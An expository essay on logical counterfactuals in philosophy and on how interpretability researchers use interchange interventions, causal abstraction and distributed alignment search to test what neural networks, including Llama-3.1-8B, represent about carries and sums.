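# Interventions on neural network activations and the problem of logical counterfactuals

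## Why it is hard to ask what would follow if a mathematical fact were false

A logical counterfactual is a statement about what would follow if some false statement of mathematics or logic were true, such as what would follow if 7 + 4 were 9, or if a program that returns 5 returned 3. It is a kind of counterpossible, which is the philosophical term for any conditional whose supposition is impossible. Logical counterfactuals matter to researchers who want to know what an artificial neural network represents as well as what it outputs. The obvious way to find out what it represents is to ask how the output would change if some fact changed. This works for a fact about the weather, but a fact about numbers cannot change.

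A neural network is a program that turns an input into an output through a long series of additions, multiplications and other simple operations. Training fixes some of the numbers involved, the weights. The numbers that depend on the input are activations: an activation is a number, or vector of numbers, that the network computes internally while processing an input. A single pass from input to output is a forward run, and it is deterministic. With the same weights and the same input, every activation comes out the same each time, and so does the output. (Chatbots vary their replies because a random draw picks among candidate words after the forward run has finished.)

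A network that adds two-digit numbers answers 91 when given 27 + 64. A person working on paper would add the units first, find that 7 + 4 makes 11, which exceeds 9, then write down 1 and carry 1 into the tens column. The correct answer does not show whether the network registered that 7 + 4 exceeds 9. It could in principle have memorised the answers to all 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers, and a table of those answers would contain no information about carrying.

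One way to tell whether a network adds 27 + 64 column by column or looks the answer up would be to find out what it would answer if 7 + 4 did not exceed 9. If it adds by column, it should lose the carry and answer 81 instead of 91. If it looks the answer up, it should still answer 91. But 7 + 4 cannot fail to exceed 9, so no input can create this situation. We could change the problem to 27 + 62, whose units digits sum to exactly 9, but both methods would give 89. The new problem also replaces the fact about 7 + 4 with a fact about 7 + 2 that was true all along.

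### Closest worlds and vacuous truth

The standard philosophical account of counterfactuals dates from the late 1960s and early 1970s. In *A Theory of Conditionals*, Stalnaker (1968) began by asking how a person decides whether to believe an "if" statement. Building on a suggestion by F. P. Ramsey, Stalnaker proposed that the person hypothetically add the supposition to their beliefs, make whatever adjustments consistency requires, and see whether the conclusion then holds. To explain when such a statement is true, Stalnaker replaced the adjusted beliefs with a possible world, a complete way things might have been. "If A, then B" is true when B is true in a world where A holds and everything else differs as little as possible from the actual world.

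David Lewis reached a similar view. He opened a 1973 book on the subject with the sentence "If kangaroos had no tails, they would topple over" (Arregui 2025, *Counterfactuals*). To evaluate it, we consider the situations in which kangaroos have no tails but which otherwise resemble the actual situation as closely as possible. In those situations, gravity and the rest of the kangaroo's build are the same, so kangaroos topple over. A world in which tailless kangaroos walk on crutches is also possible, but it does not count because it is less like the actual world.

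This account handles ordinary questions about the adding network. If someone had typed 27 + 62, the network would have answered 89, because in the closest worlds where someone types that, the network has the same weights and the computer still works. People can disagree about what makes one world closer than another, and Stalnaker left the criteria largely to context. But no criteria would help with the question of what would follow if 7 + 4 were not 11, because there are no possible worlds where that is true.

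The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) gives the rule in a form that shows what happens next. "If A were the case, C would be the case" is true when either of these conditions holds:

- there is no accessible world (no world possible in the relevant sense) where A is true;
- some accessible world where A and C are both true is closer than any where A is true and C is false.

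An impossible supposition always meets the first condition, so the conditional is true whatever C is. Logicians call this vacuous truth. "Every dragon in Norway is a vegetarian" is true in the same way, because there are no dragons in Norway. Stalnaker's version reaches the same result differently. It adds an "absurd world" in which every contradiction and all its consequences hold. A selection function, the rule that picks out the relevant world, may choose the absurd world only when the supposition is impossible. Everything is true in that world, so again every conclusion follows. Stalnaker also defined a necessary statement as one that would be true if it were false.

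The sentence "had 7 + 4 not exceeded 9, the network would have answered 81" is therefore true, and it remains true if we replace 81 with 91 or 6. All of these sentences are true of both the column-adding network and the memorised table, so we can't use them to distinguish the two.

The standard account counts a counterfactual as true whenever its antecedent is impossible, which many people find hard to accept. Thomas Hobbes, for example, believed he had squared the circle, which would mean constructing a square equal in area to a given circle with only a compass and straightedge. This is impossible, so the standard account counts as true a sentence from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that sounds plainly false: "If Hobbes had squared the circle, he would have eliminated world hunger". Defenders of the account, including Lewis and Stalnaker, accept that verdict. Opponents have proposed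 adding impossible worlds to the possible ones, but they then have to say which impossible worlds are closest to the actual one.

Stalnaker's informal procedure is hard to apply to a false mathematical supposition. Suppose that 7 + 4 is at most 9, and make the adjustments that consistency requires. Subtracting 7 from both sides gives the result that 4 is at most 2. To block that step, we have to give up something about subtraction, the ordering of the numbers, or the meaning of "4", and the supposition does not determine which. The network adds a further difficulty because a forward run consists largely of additions and multiplications, so a change in arithmetic may alter the run at places that have nothing to do with carrying digits. The supposition was meant to vary one fact that the network might be registering, but it also affects the computation that would register it.

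### Knowledge of truths that could not have been false

The same difficulty appears in the theory of knowledge, where philosophers have used a counterfactual much like the one about 7 + 4 to test whether somebody knows something. In *Knowledge and Scepticism*, an abridged reprint of work from 1981, Nozick (1988) asked what knowledge requires beyond true belief. Edmund Gettier had shown that justification is not enough. In Nozick's version of the problem, a man has excellent evidence that one visitor in his office owns a Ford. That visitor no longer owns one, but the other visitor, a stranger, does. The man's belief that somebody in the office owns a Ford is justified, but it is true only by luck.

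Nozick's remedy is the sensitivity condition, which requires that if the statement were not true, the person would not believe it. The man in the office fails this condition because, if neither visitor had owned a Ford, he would still have believed that somebody did. His evidence about the first visitor would have been just as good. Nozick added a matching condition, that if the statement were true, the person would believe it, and said that a belief meeting both conditions "tracks" the truth.

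For the adding network, the condition is that if 7 + 4 did not exceed 9, the network would not register that it does. Here "register" means only that something inside the network stands for the fact, which leaves open whether networks have beliefs. On the closest-worlds account, the condition holds automatically, because there are no worlds in which 7 + 4 fails to exceed 9, and so none in which the network wrongly registers that it does. Blome-Tillmann uses the same argument in *Sensitivity Actually* to derive the general result that every belief in a necessary truth is sensitive by default, however the believer came by it.

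Roland and Cogburn's *Anti-Luck Epistemologies and Necessary Truths* illustrates this oddity with two broken instruments. Sam walks past Big Ben at three o'clock and believes that it is three because the clock says so, but the clock stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. Sam's belief is true by luck, and it fails the sensitivity condition because Sam would have believed the same thing at five to three. Later Sam uses a calculator to check whether 131,071 is prime. A neighbour's experiments have damaged its circuit board, so it reports that every number is prime. Since 131,071 is in fact prime, Sam's belief is again true by luck, but this time it satisfies the sensitivity condition.

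Blome-Tillmann extends the point by turning an ordinary lucky belief into a necessary one. Hannah believes that Federer has just won the Wimbledon final. He has, but she has been watching last year's match, which the BBC broadcast because of a technical fault. Her belief is insensitive. In a second version, the same broadcast leads her to believe that either Federer has just won or 4657 is a prime number, though she has no idea whether 4657 is prime. Since it is, the whole statement is a necessary truth, and her belief is now sensitive even though she has learned nothing. I think this is the more damaging example, because it suggests that insensitivity never fully explained her ignorance, even in the ordinary case.

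Nozick's matching condition does a little better. Since 7 + 4 exceeds 9 in every possible world, the condition requires the believer to keep believing it in all nearby worlds, and a wavering believer would fail. Blome-Tillmann reads Nozick as having added the condition to deal with necessary truths. *Knowledge and Scepticism* gives a different reason, based on the case of a person floating in a tank. Scientists stimulate his brain and happen to give him the true belief that he is floating in a tank. But a stuck device also meets the matching condition. As long as Sam keeps consulting the broken calculator, it will keep classifying 131,071 as prime. Similarly, a network could have an activation that researchers read as "there is a carry" and that has the same value on every input. It would be right about 27 + 64 on every run, so it would meet both of Nozick's conditions for that sum. It would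 be wrong about 27 + 62, but neither condition covers other sums. Later repairs cover them by judging the method behind a belief instead of the single belief.

### Why conditional probability does not help

Someone impatient with possible worlds might try probability instead. The conditional probability of B given A, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines it, is the probability that both are true divided by the probability of A:

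P(B | A) = P(A and B) / P(A)

Conditioning on the false statement has the advantage of being a calculation, but it requires dividing by the probability that 7 + 4 does not exceed 9. That probability is zero, so the result is undefined. Conditioning on the output fails for the same reason. For fixed weights and a fixed input, the network answers 91 with probability one and 81 with probability zero, so the probability that it registered a carry given that it answered 81 is also undefined.

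In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) meet the same obstacle with a deterministic agent and consider whether a little randomness would remove it. Randomness makes the fraction defined, but the result can reflect what probably caused the action instead of what the action would lead to. In their example, an agent is almost certain to take an inferior action and will take the best one only if cosmic rays strike it. Given that it takes the best action, the agent should conclude that radiation has damaged it and pay a good deal to have itself reset, even though the action itself may be harmless. The same would happen with an adding network on a computer whose memory fails once in a trillion runs. Given that the network answered 81, the most likely explanation is a memory fault, so the answer tells us almost nothing about how the network handles carries.

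Choosing the problem at random is more promising. If every pair of units digits is equally likely, 45 pairs in 100 produce a carry, and researchers can compare the network's activations on those pairs with its activations on the other 55. But the two groups also differ in the size of their digits, which add up to about 12.7 on average with a carry and 6 without. An activation that merely grew with the size of the digits would differ between the groups too, and the averages alone would not distinguish it from one that records the carry. Moreover, these probabilities describe sums in general, whereas in a particular sum such as 27 + 64 the digits make the carry certain.

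A person who has not yet done the sum can assign a sensible probability to 7 + 4 being at most 9, just as someone can know a program's source code and the laws of logic without knowing what the program will return. Soares and Fallenstein thought that a theory of this logical uncertainty might help somewhat with the problem of logical counterfactuals, and wrote in 2014 that no satisfactory one existed. Even a good theory would not fully answer the question about the network, because it would describe what a person should expect before calculating, and people ask that question when they already know that 7 + 4 is 11.

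### Agents that suppose something false about their own program

Soares and Fallenstein came to the problem from agent foundations, a branch of theoretical AI research that studies idealised reasoners and decision-makers. They wanted to define what it means to choose the best available action. The obvious definition is to work out what would happen after each action and take the one with the best result. If the agent is a deterministic program in a deterministic environment, it will take exactly one action. To evaluate any other action, it must suppose that its own program returns an output it does not return.

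Causal decision theory treats an action as a physical event and imagines changing it while holding fixed everything it does not cause. Soares and Fallenstein object to this approach with a Prisoner's Dilemma between an agent and its exact copy. Each player gets $2 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets $3 and a lone cooperator gets nothing. If the copy cooperates with some fixed probability p, cooperating is worth 2p and defecting is worth 2p + 1, so defecting looks $1 better whatever p is. But the calculation relies on cases where one program cooperates and its duplicate defects, which cannot happen. Many decision theorists accept the conclusion and defect. Soares and Fallenstein instead want the agent to suppose a different output for the algorithm wherever it runs, so that both players change together. The agent is then making a supposition about a mathematical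 fact, namely what a certain function returns.

Formal proofs offer one way to define what would happen if an agent's program returned a different choice. A procedure takes the possible outcomes in order, starting with the best, and searches for a proof in Peano arithmetic (standard axioms for the whole numbers) that if the program returns a given choice, that outcome results. It recommends the first choice for which it finds such a proof. This can fail when the program always returns Low. Suppose High would earn 3, Medium 2 and Low 1. Peano arithmetic proves that the program does not return Medium. Anything follows from a false supposition, so it also proves that if the program returns Medium, the outcome is 3. The procedure may therefore recommend Medium on the basis of a valid proof, even though Medium would earn only 2.

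The procedure avoids this problem when the program under study is the procedure itself. If it proved that it would not make some choice, it could then prove that the choice led to the best outcome, and would make it, contradicting the first proof. So no such proof exists as long as Peano arithmetic is consistent. This does not help with the program that always returns Low, or with the adding network. Anyone with the network's weights and enough patience can prove that it answers 91 to 27 + 64. They can then easily prove that if it answers 81, it has registered a carry, and also that if it answers 81, it has not.

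Replacing proofs with probabilities brings back the division by zero. Soares and Fallenstein end by asking which laws of logic would fail if a deterministic algorithm returned something other than what it returns, and what would follow for other algorithms. They cannot answer either question. An exact copy of the algorithm should presumably change with it, but they also describe an opponent that does what the agent does 80% of the time, and others that act on a rough model of the agent without containing its program. It is unclear how far the change should spread among these, just as it is unclear how far a change in 7 + 4 should spread through arithmetic. Soares and Fallenstein allow that the questions may have no meaning.

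Their case differs from the adding network's in one way that matters for experiments. The adding network, considered as a mathematical function, necessarily returns 91 for 27 + 64, just as 7 + 4 necessarily exceeds 9, so it is impossible for it to return anything else. But the computer that runs the network is a physical object, and it could display 81 without violating arithmetic if a fault flipped a bit in its memory or a researcher stopped the run halfway and overwrote an activation.

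## How interventions on activations test what a network represents

Researchers routinely test hypotheses about what a network represents by overwriting an activation, a number computed inside the network, partway through a forward pass. They let the remaining operations run and check whether the output changes as the hypothesis predicts. For example, if an activation records the carry in 27 + 64, replacing it with the value that stands for "no carry" should change the answer from 91 to 81. To derive such predictions systematically, researchers write the hypothesis as a small algorithm and make the same kind of change to the algorithm.

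### Causal models and hard interventions

A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule that computes its value from other variables. In symbols, M = (V, F), where V contains the variables and their ranges of possible values, and F contains their rules. Input variables have constant rules, which the experimenter resets for each new input. If no variable depends on itself, even indirectly, the rules determine all the other values, which we can compute by working forward from the inputs. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, write Run(M) for the resulting values of all the variables.

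*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods that look for variables inside language models, includes a causal model of column addition. Its inputs are the tens and units digits of the two numbers, and its rules amount to these:

- Carry is 1 if the units digits add up to more than 9, and 0 otherwise.
- Units is the last digit of the sum of the units digits.
- Leading is the sum of the tens digits plus Carry.

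For 27 + 64, Carry is 1, Units is 1 and Leading is 2 + 6 + 1 = 9, so the answer is 91.

A hard intervention replaces a variable's rule with a constant and leaves every other rule unchanged. If we set Carry to 0, Leading becomes 2 + 6 + 0 = 8. Units stays at 1 because its rule uses only the digits 7 and 4. The altered model outputs 81.

A neural network fits the same definition. Each activation is a variable, and its rule is the arithmetic that computes it from earlier activations. Researchers can therefore intervene on a network in the same sense that they intervene on the algorithm. Software lets them read and overwrite any activation exactly, whereas neuroscientists have no such access to a brain.

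### Taking the new value from another run

Nobody knows in advance which number stands for "no carry" in a particular network. An interchange intervention gets round this by copying the number from a run in which there was no carry. The base input is the one whose run the researcher alters, and the source input is the one that supplies the new value. With 27 + 64 as the base and 18 + 11 as the source, the procedure is:

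1. Run the network on 18 + 11.
2. Store the value of the activation under test.
3. Run the network on 27 + 64 as far as that activation.
4. Overwrite the activation with the stored value.
5. Finish the run and read the answer.

If N is the network, A the activation, b the base and s the source, the result is

N_{A ← A(s)}(b)

where A(s) is the value that A takes when the network processes s in the normal way. Practitioners usually call this activation patching, although that name also covers experiments that insert zeros, averages or other values.

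We perform the same operation on the algorithm. In 18 + 11 the units digits add up to 9, so Carry is 0, and copying that 0 into the calculation for 27 + 64 gives 81. The hypothesis passes this test if the network also answers 81.

Other answers would also be informative. If the network still answers 91, the rest of the run did not use whatever changed. If it answers 89, the activation probably supplied the whole sum of the units digits, which is 9 in the source, and the network took both the carry and the written digit from that sum. An answer of 29 would mean that the source's entire answer was copied over. A network that looks up memorised answers has no separate place for the carry, so it could produce 81 only by accident.

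A single pair of inputs proves little, because overwriting an activation might lower every answer by 10 whether or not a carry was involved. To rule this out, researchers also run the test in reverse. With 18 + 11 as the base and 27 + 64 as the source, the algorithm predicts 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 for the leading digit and 9 for the units, so the network should answer 39. They also use pairs in which both sums have a carry, where the swap should change nothing. In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021), Geiger, Lu and colleagues describe the ideal version of the experiment for a network that adds three single-digit numbers. The researcher tries every possible base with every possible source and checks whether the network and the algorithm agree each time.

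### What it takes for an algorithm to describe a network

Agreement across a whole set of interventions has a formal definition. Let L be the detailed, low-level system (here the network) and H the simpler, high-level algorithm. A function τ translates complete states of the network into complete states of the algorithm, and a function ω translates interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. H is an exact transformation of L if, for every intervention i in a chosen set,

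τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

The left side is the result of intervening on the network, running it and translating the resulting state. The right side is the result of translating the intervention first and then running the algorithm. The two results must be equal. When i only sets the inputs, this means the algorithm must correctly describe the network's ordinary runs. For other interventions, the algorithm must correctly describe runs that no input would produce.

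Some network states and interventions may have no counterpart in the algorithm, but every state of the algorithm and every permitted intervention on it must have a counterpart in the network. The full definition in Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), *Causal Abstraction*, also requires that if one intervention extends another, the translation of the first extends the translation of the second.

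This definition is very general because τ may translate the network's state as a whole. A constructive abstraction instead gives each variable X of the algorithm its own group of activations, Π_X, and a function π_X that converts the values in that group into a value of X. The groups may not overlap, and activations outside them are discarded. H is a constructive abstraction of L if the τ and ω built from these groups and functions satisfy the equation above. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues prove that every such translation consists of discarding some variables, merging others into groups, and merging values that differ only in unimportant detail.

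A network small enough to check by hand shows how the definition works. Its task comes from experiments on infants and chimpanzees, in which a subject sees two pairs of objects and has to judge whether the two pairs are alike in being matched or mismatched. Two identical squares and two identical circles count as alike, and so do two mismatched pairs. The obvious algorithm has inputs A1 to A4 and three further variables:

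- B1 is 1 if A1 equals A2, and 0 otherwise.
- B2 is 1 if A3 equals A4, and 0 otherwise.
- C, the answer, is 1 if B1 equals B2, and 0 otherwise.

The network, which Geiger, Harding and Icard wrote by hand, takes four numbers x1 to x4, which are 0 or 1 in this example. It uses a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative numbers into 0. The first layer computes four activations:

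h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2), h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1), h3 = ReLU(x3 − x4), h4 = ReLU(x4 − x3)

If x1 and x2 are equal, h1 and h2 are both 0. If they differ, one of the two is 1. So the sum p = h1 + h2 is 0 for a matched first pair and 1 for a mismatched one, and q = h3 + h4 does the same for the second pair. The second layer computes ReLU(p − q), ReLU(q − p), p and q. The output adds the first two of these and subtracts 0.99 times each of the others:

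y = ReLU( ReLU(p − q) + ReLU(q − p) − 0.99p − 0.99q )

The network's answer is "yes" if y is 0 and "no" if y is positive. (Geiger, Harding and Icard print the two weights as +0.99, which would make the network answer "no" when both pairs are mismatched. The larger version of the network in Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues has the minus signs.)

The proposed translation pairs B1 with the group {h1, h2} and B2 with {h3, h4}. A group translates to 1, meaning "same", if its two values are equal, and to 0 if they differ. C corresponds to y, where 1 means "yes". The second layer has no counterpart in the algorithm.

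In the base input (1, 1, 0, 1), the first pair matches and the second does not. The first layer gives (0, 0, 0, 1), so p = 0 and q = 1, and the output is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, or "no". The source input (1, 0, 1, 1) gives h1 = 1 and h2 = 0. Copying those two values into the base run changes the first layer to (1, 0, 0, 1), so p and q are both 1 and the output is ReLU(0 − 1.98) = 0, or "yes". In the algorithm, B1 = 0 comes from the source and B2 = 0 from the base. They are equal, so C is 1. The network's output matches the algorithm's, even though the first pair of inputs in the altered run is still 1 and 1.

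There are 16 possible inputs and so 256 combinations of base and source for B1 alone. It isn't necessary to try them all, because everything after the first layer depends only on p and q:

| p | q | y | Network's answer | B1 | B2 | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | yes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.01 | no | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.01 | no | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | yes | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Swapping either group, or both at once, always leads to one of these four rows, and the network agrees with the algorithm in each. The algorithm is therefore a constructive abstraction of the network, as long as the translation is left undefined when h1 and h2 are both 1. The rule "equal values mean same" would translate these values as a matched pair, but p would be 2 and the network would treat the pair as mismatched. No input produces these values, since x1 − x2 and x2 − x1 cannot both be positive.

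### Scoring a partial match

Trained networks rarely match an algorithm perfectly, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of interchange interventions after which the network outputs what the algorithm predicts. A perfect match gives 100%. The measure compares only final outputs, and in practice researchers compute it on a sample of base and source pairs. A high score supports the proposed match on those pairs but does not establish an exact abstraction, as *PLOT* (Chang, Datla and Goldfeld, 2026) points out.

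The score also depends on how researchers choose the pairs. If they draw the units digits at random, 45% of sums have a carry, so the base and source have the same carry value with probability 0.45² + 0.55², or 50.5%. For those pairs, the algorithm predicts that the swap won't change the answer. An activation that has no effect would therefore score about 50%. To avoid this, *MIB* uses carry pairs for which the predicted answer always differs from the original. Chang and colleagues report separate figures for pairs in which the swap should change the variable and pairs in which it should not.

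### Looking for a variable that is spread over many activations

In the hand-built network, each variable of the algorithm had its own activations. Training does not usually produce such a tidy arrangement. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show what can go wrong with a network that computes "x1 and x2" for inputs of 0 (false) or 1 (true). It has two activations:

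h1 = 0.94·x1 − 0.34·x2

h2 = 0.34·x1 + 0.94·x2

The point (h1, h2) is (x1, x2) rotated by 20 degrees, since 0.94 and 0.34 are the cosine and sine of 20 degrees. The network outputs "true" if h1 + h2 exceeds 1.8. Only the input (1, 1) exceeds this threshold, with a sum of 1.88, so the network is always correct.

The natural algorithm stores each input in its own variable and then checks whether both are true. Suppose we pair the first variable with h1. With the base (0, 1) and the source (1, 1), the swap changes the algorithm's first variable to true, so the algorithm outputs "true". In the network, the source supplies h1 = 0.60, while h2 keeps its base value of 0.94. The total is 1.54, and the network outputs "false". The swap fails because h2 also depends on x1 but wasn't updated.

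Turning the activations back through 20 degrees before swapping fixes the problem. In the turned coordinates, the first number is exactly x1 and the second is x2. Replacing the first number changes the base from (0, 1) to (1, 1), and turning the result forward again gives h1 = 0.60 and h2 = 1.28. The total is 1.88, so the network outputs "true". The network represented each input along its own direction in the space of activations, and neither direction lined up with a single neuron.

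In this example we knew the angle. Distributed alignment search, the method that Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced, learns it. The researcher chooses a layer and a number of directions, k, and starts with an arbitrary rotation. For a base with activations h_b and a source with activations h_s, the method inserts

h = h_b + R(Rᵀh_s − Rᵀh_b)

R is a matrix whose k columns are perpendicular directions of length 1, and Rᵀh gives the coordinates of h along those directions. The formula replaces the base's coordinates along these directions with the source's and leaves everything perpendicular to them unchanged. The network then finishes its run, and a loss function measures how far its output is from the output that the algorithm predicts. Gradient descent, the procedure used to train networks, adjusts the rotation slightly to reduce the loss. The network's weights stay fixed, so only the directions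 used to describe its activations change.

A rotation is one kind of alignment map, an invertible function that re-describes a network's activations so that researchers can pair parts of the new description with an algorithm's variables. The map need not be linear, and *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that entries using non-linear functions did substantially better at locating variables on the *MIB* benchmark.

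Geiger, Wu and colleagues tried their method on a network that had learned the two-pairs task from examples. Each object was a random list of numbers, and the network classified new objects perfectly. With a learned rotation in the first layer, interchange intervention accuracy for B1 and B2 reached 1.00. A search through blocks of neighbouring neurons reached 0.60, and the unrotated arrangement closest to the learned rotation reached 0.73. Guessing would give about 0.50, because the answer is yes or no. These accuracies are the best of three runs, measured on the same pairs the method used to learn its rotation.

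They also tested an algorithm that stores the identity of the first object and makes all the comparisons in the last step. It solves the task just as well, but no rotation brought its score above 0.55. So interventions can distinguish between two algorithms that give the same answer to every input, which is necessary for telling column addition from memorised answers.

Later work complicates the claim that single neurons fail. Chang and colleagues trained ten networks on the same task and measured accuracy on held-out pairs. Learned rotations averaged 0.997, and weighted combinations of ordinary neurons averaged 0.993. The weighted method can select any neurons and amplify the change it inserts, so it does more than swap values. Still, the low score of 0.60 seems to reflect a narrow search at least as much as how the network stores the two comparisons.

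Rotation mattered more in their second task, which is also closer to the adding network. They trained small networks to add two four-digit binary numbers, reading one column at a time from the right. The network passes only a list of 16 numbers from one column to the next, so that list must contain the information about the carry. Learned rotations located the three internal carries with an average accuracy of 0.991 on held-out pairs, compared with 0.79 for the best method restricted to ordinary neurons.

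Even a perfect score leaves some doubt about what a network represents. Geiger, Wu and colleagues also studied BERT, a language model, after training it to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The sentences in each pair differed by one word, such as "taxi" and "car". A rotation located the variable "the first word entails the second" with an accuracy of 1.00. But a second rotation split the same activations almost perfectly into one part for the first word and another for the second. BERT was storing the two words separately, and swapping both had the same effect as swapping the relation between them. In the two-pairs network, a similar search for the first object in the activations for B1 had an accuracy of 0.51, no better than chance.

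The same ambiguity affects the adding network. If it answers 81 after the swap, the activation may hold the carry. The activation may instead hold the source's units digits, 8 and 1, in which case the network works out the carry later and computes the written digit elsewhere. A second search for those digits could distinguish the two cases.

### Sums and carries in a large language model

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) used these methods to study how Meta's language model Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?". Earlier work had found that such models represent the months in a circle. A model might therefore find the answer by moving six steps round that circle, or it might add 6 and 8 to get 14, then convert 14 into February.

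The researchers first used distributed alignment search to find where the model stores the starting month. Copying the month from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should produce December. Such swaps worked more than 95% of the time when made just before a particular block of neurons in the 18th layer, but accuracy was about 80 percentage points lower just after it. This suggests that the block combines the starting month with the number of months to add.

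The researchers then copied activations between different kinds of question. If the model answers "six months after August" by computing 6 + 8 = 14 and then converting 14 to February, the part of the model that answers ordinary sums should be able to use the 14. They inserted activations from that question into prompts of the form "a + b =", and the model's answer became 14. Across all the month questions, the model gave the predicted sum, or a number 100 too high such as 114, in more than 60% of cases. It never answered with a month. Questions with the same correct month but different sums, such as 3 and 15 for March, produced different numbers. When the researchers instead inserted activations from "6 + 8 =" into questions about months, the model answered February.

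The model's ordinary answers did not reveal any of this, because "February" is correct however the model arrives at it. The method can also help explain errors. The model gets questions such as "twenty months after October" wrong, but when the researchers inserted activations from such questions into a sum, the correct total (30 in this case) appeared 63% of the time. In those cases, the model had added correctly but made a mistake when converting the total into a month.

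Attempts to find the carry in the same model have been less successful. Llama-3.1-8B answers over 99% of two-digit additions correctly, but *Parasite Features* (2026) reports that rotations cannot align its activations with the carry. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) describes a similar failure in models that write out an addition column by column. The researchers trained rotations on 1,024 pairs of four-digit problems that differed in a carry, then tested them on 64 other pairs. The swap produced the predicted answer for one of the 64 pairs in a model after supervised fine-tuning, and for eight in the fully trained version.

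If a search for the carry variable fails, the model may have no such variable, or it may store one in a form that the method cannot find. *MIB* allows for both explanations. Work by Feucht and colleagues gives some support to the first. They found that Llama-3.1-8B represents a sum by its position in repeating cycles of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Positions in a cycle can be added directly, just as adding 4 hours to 9 o'clock gives 1 o'clock. In the cycle of 100, adding 27 and 64 gives 91 without carrying from 7 + 4. If the model adds this way, it has no carry to remove, so the question of what it would answer without one does not clearly apply. The same kind of search easily found the carry in the small binary adders, which had to pass it along, so its failure here is some evidence that the model has no carry variable.

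### Three conditions for representation

An activation may behave like the variable Carry without it being obvious that the activation represents the carry. Machine-learning researchers often call any activation a "representation", but philosophers of cognitive science reserve the word for states that help to explain a system's successes and failures. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, draws three conditions from that literature. A pattern of activations represents a property of the input if:

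- the activations carry information about the property;
- the system uses that information to perform its task;
- it is possible, at least in principle, for an activation to misrepresent the property.

Harding offers these as building blocks for a theory of representation and does not claim that they are strictly necessary and sufficient.

To check the information condition, researchers usually train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the property from activations. For the carry, they would record activations from many sums, label each sum by whether it has a carry, train the probe on some of them and test it on the rest. If the probe predicts well on new sums, the activations contain information about the carry. This test already rules out the constant activation that met both of Nozick's conditions for 27 + 64, because no probe could use it to tell sums apart.

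A probe only reads activations, however, so it cannot show whether the network uses the information. In an example from Geiger, Lu and colleagues, a network receives three numbers and computes three activations: the sum of the first two numbers, the sum of all three, and the third number alone. Its output is a copy of the second activation. A probe can read the sum of the first two numbers perfectly from the first activation. But if the base input is (1, 2, 3) and we overwrite that activation with 9, its value for (4, 5, 6), the output stays at 6, because nothing later in the network depends on the first activation. If the network used it as a subtotal, the output would change to 9 + 3 = 12.

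Harding's test for use is therefore an intervention. The researcher removes the information about one property, leaves the information about other properties as intact as possible, and checks whether performance gets worse in the expected way. Suppose a model has read "the man with the children" and gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If removing information about singular and plural changes these to 50% each, the model was using that information. If the model instead gives "was" 99% and "were" 1%, it has got worse at the task in a way unrelated to number, and the intervention has probably disturbed something else. Researchers can only check the other properties they think of, so the check that other information is intact is always approximate.

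An interchange intervention tests a more specific prediction than removal does. A network that has lost all information about the carry might answer 81 or 91, whereas one given the value for "no carry" should answer 81.

Harding tests for misrepresentation by looking at the system's mistakes. If a network answered 81 to 27 + 64 without any intervention, a researcher could set the activation thought to represent the carry to the value it has when there is one. If the answer then became 91, a wrong value for the carry would explain the error. Llama-3.1-8B got some month questions wrong despite computing the right total, so a similar correction to the total would not have changed those answers.

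Interventions can also create misrepresentations. In an example from Geiger, Harding and Icard, the second pair in the two-pairs task is two smiling faces. Setting B2 to 0 gives it the value for "different" although the faces are the same, which makes the final answer wrong. Setting the carry to 0 in 27 + 64 has the same effect on the adding network. The activation takes the value it normally has when the units digits add up to 9 or less, and the rest of the network uses it as if it were correct.

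*Representation in large language models* (2025) accepts versions of the first two conditions but drops the third, misrepresentation, arguing that representation and misrepresentation do not explain anything by themselves. The disagreement has little practical effect for an activation that passes an interchange test, because the test has already put a wrong value into the network and changed its answer accordingly. It matters more for a network that never makes a mistake. No input gives such a network the wrong carry, so only an experimenter can produce the error, and whether that satisfies the third condition depends on how much weight one puts on Harding's phrase "at least in principle".

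## The view that interventions avoid impossible suppositions

Setting Carry to 0 in 27 + 64 gives the answer 81, although 7 + 4 is still 11. On one view, researchers can do this without supposing anything impossible. To find out how a network uses a carry, they replace the rule that computes it and run the resulting program. The new program is as consistent as the old one and has exactly one output.

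### Replacing a rule instead of conditioning on its result

For 27 + 64, the column-addition algorithm comes down to three equations:

Carry = 1 if 7 + 4 > 9, otherwise 0

Units = the last digit of 7 + 4

Leading = 2 + 6 + Carry

If we add a fourth equation, Carry = 0, the system has no solution, because the first equation already makes Carry 1. Conditioning on "Carry is 0" also fails, because it keeps the first equation and discards every run in which Carry is 1. No runs are left, so calculating a conditional probability would require dividing by zero. An intervention replaces the first equation with Carry = 0. The resulting system has one solution, in which Carry is 0, Units is 1 and Leading is 8.

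Pearl (2017), in *Physical and Metaphysical Counterfactuals*, calls this deletion a "mini-surgery" and gives a practical reason for it. People who visit a doctor are more likely to be ill than people who don't, so anyone who chose actions by conditional probability would avoid doctors to stay healthy. The surgery removes whatever normally causes the visit, including illness, so the visit stops being evidence of illness. Conditioning gives bad advice about visiting a doctor, and it gives no answer at all for 27 + 64.

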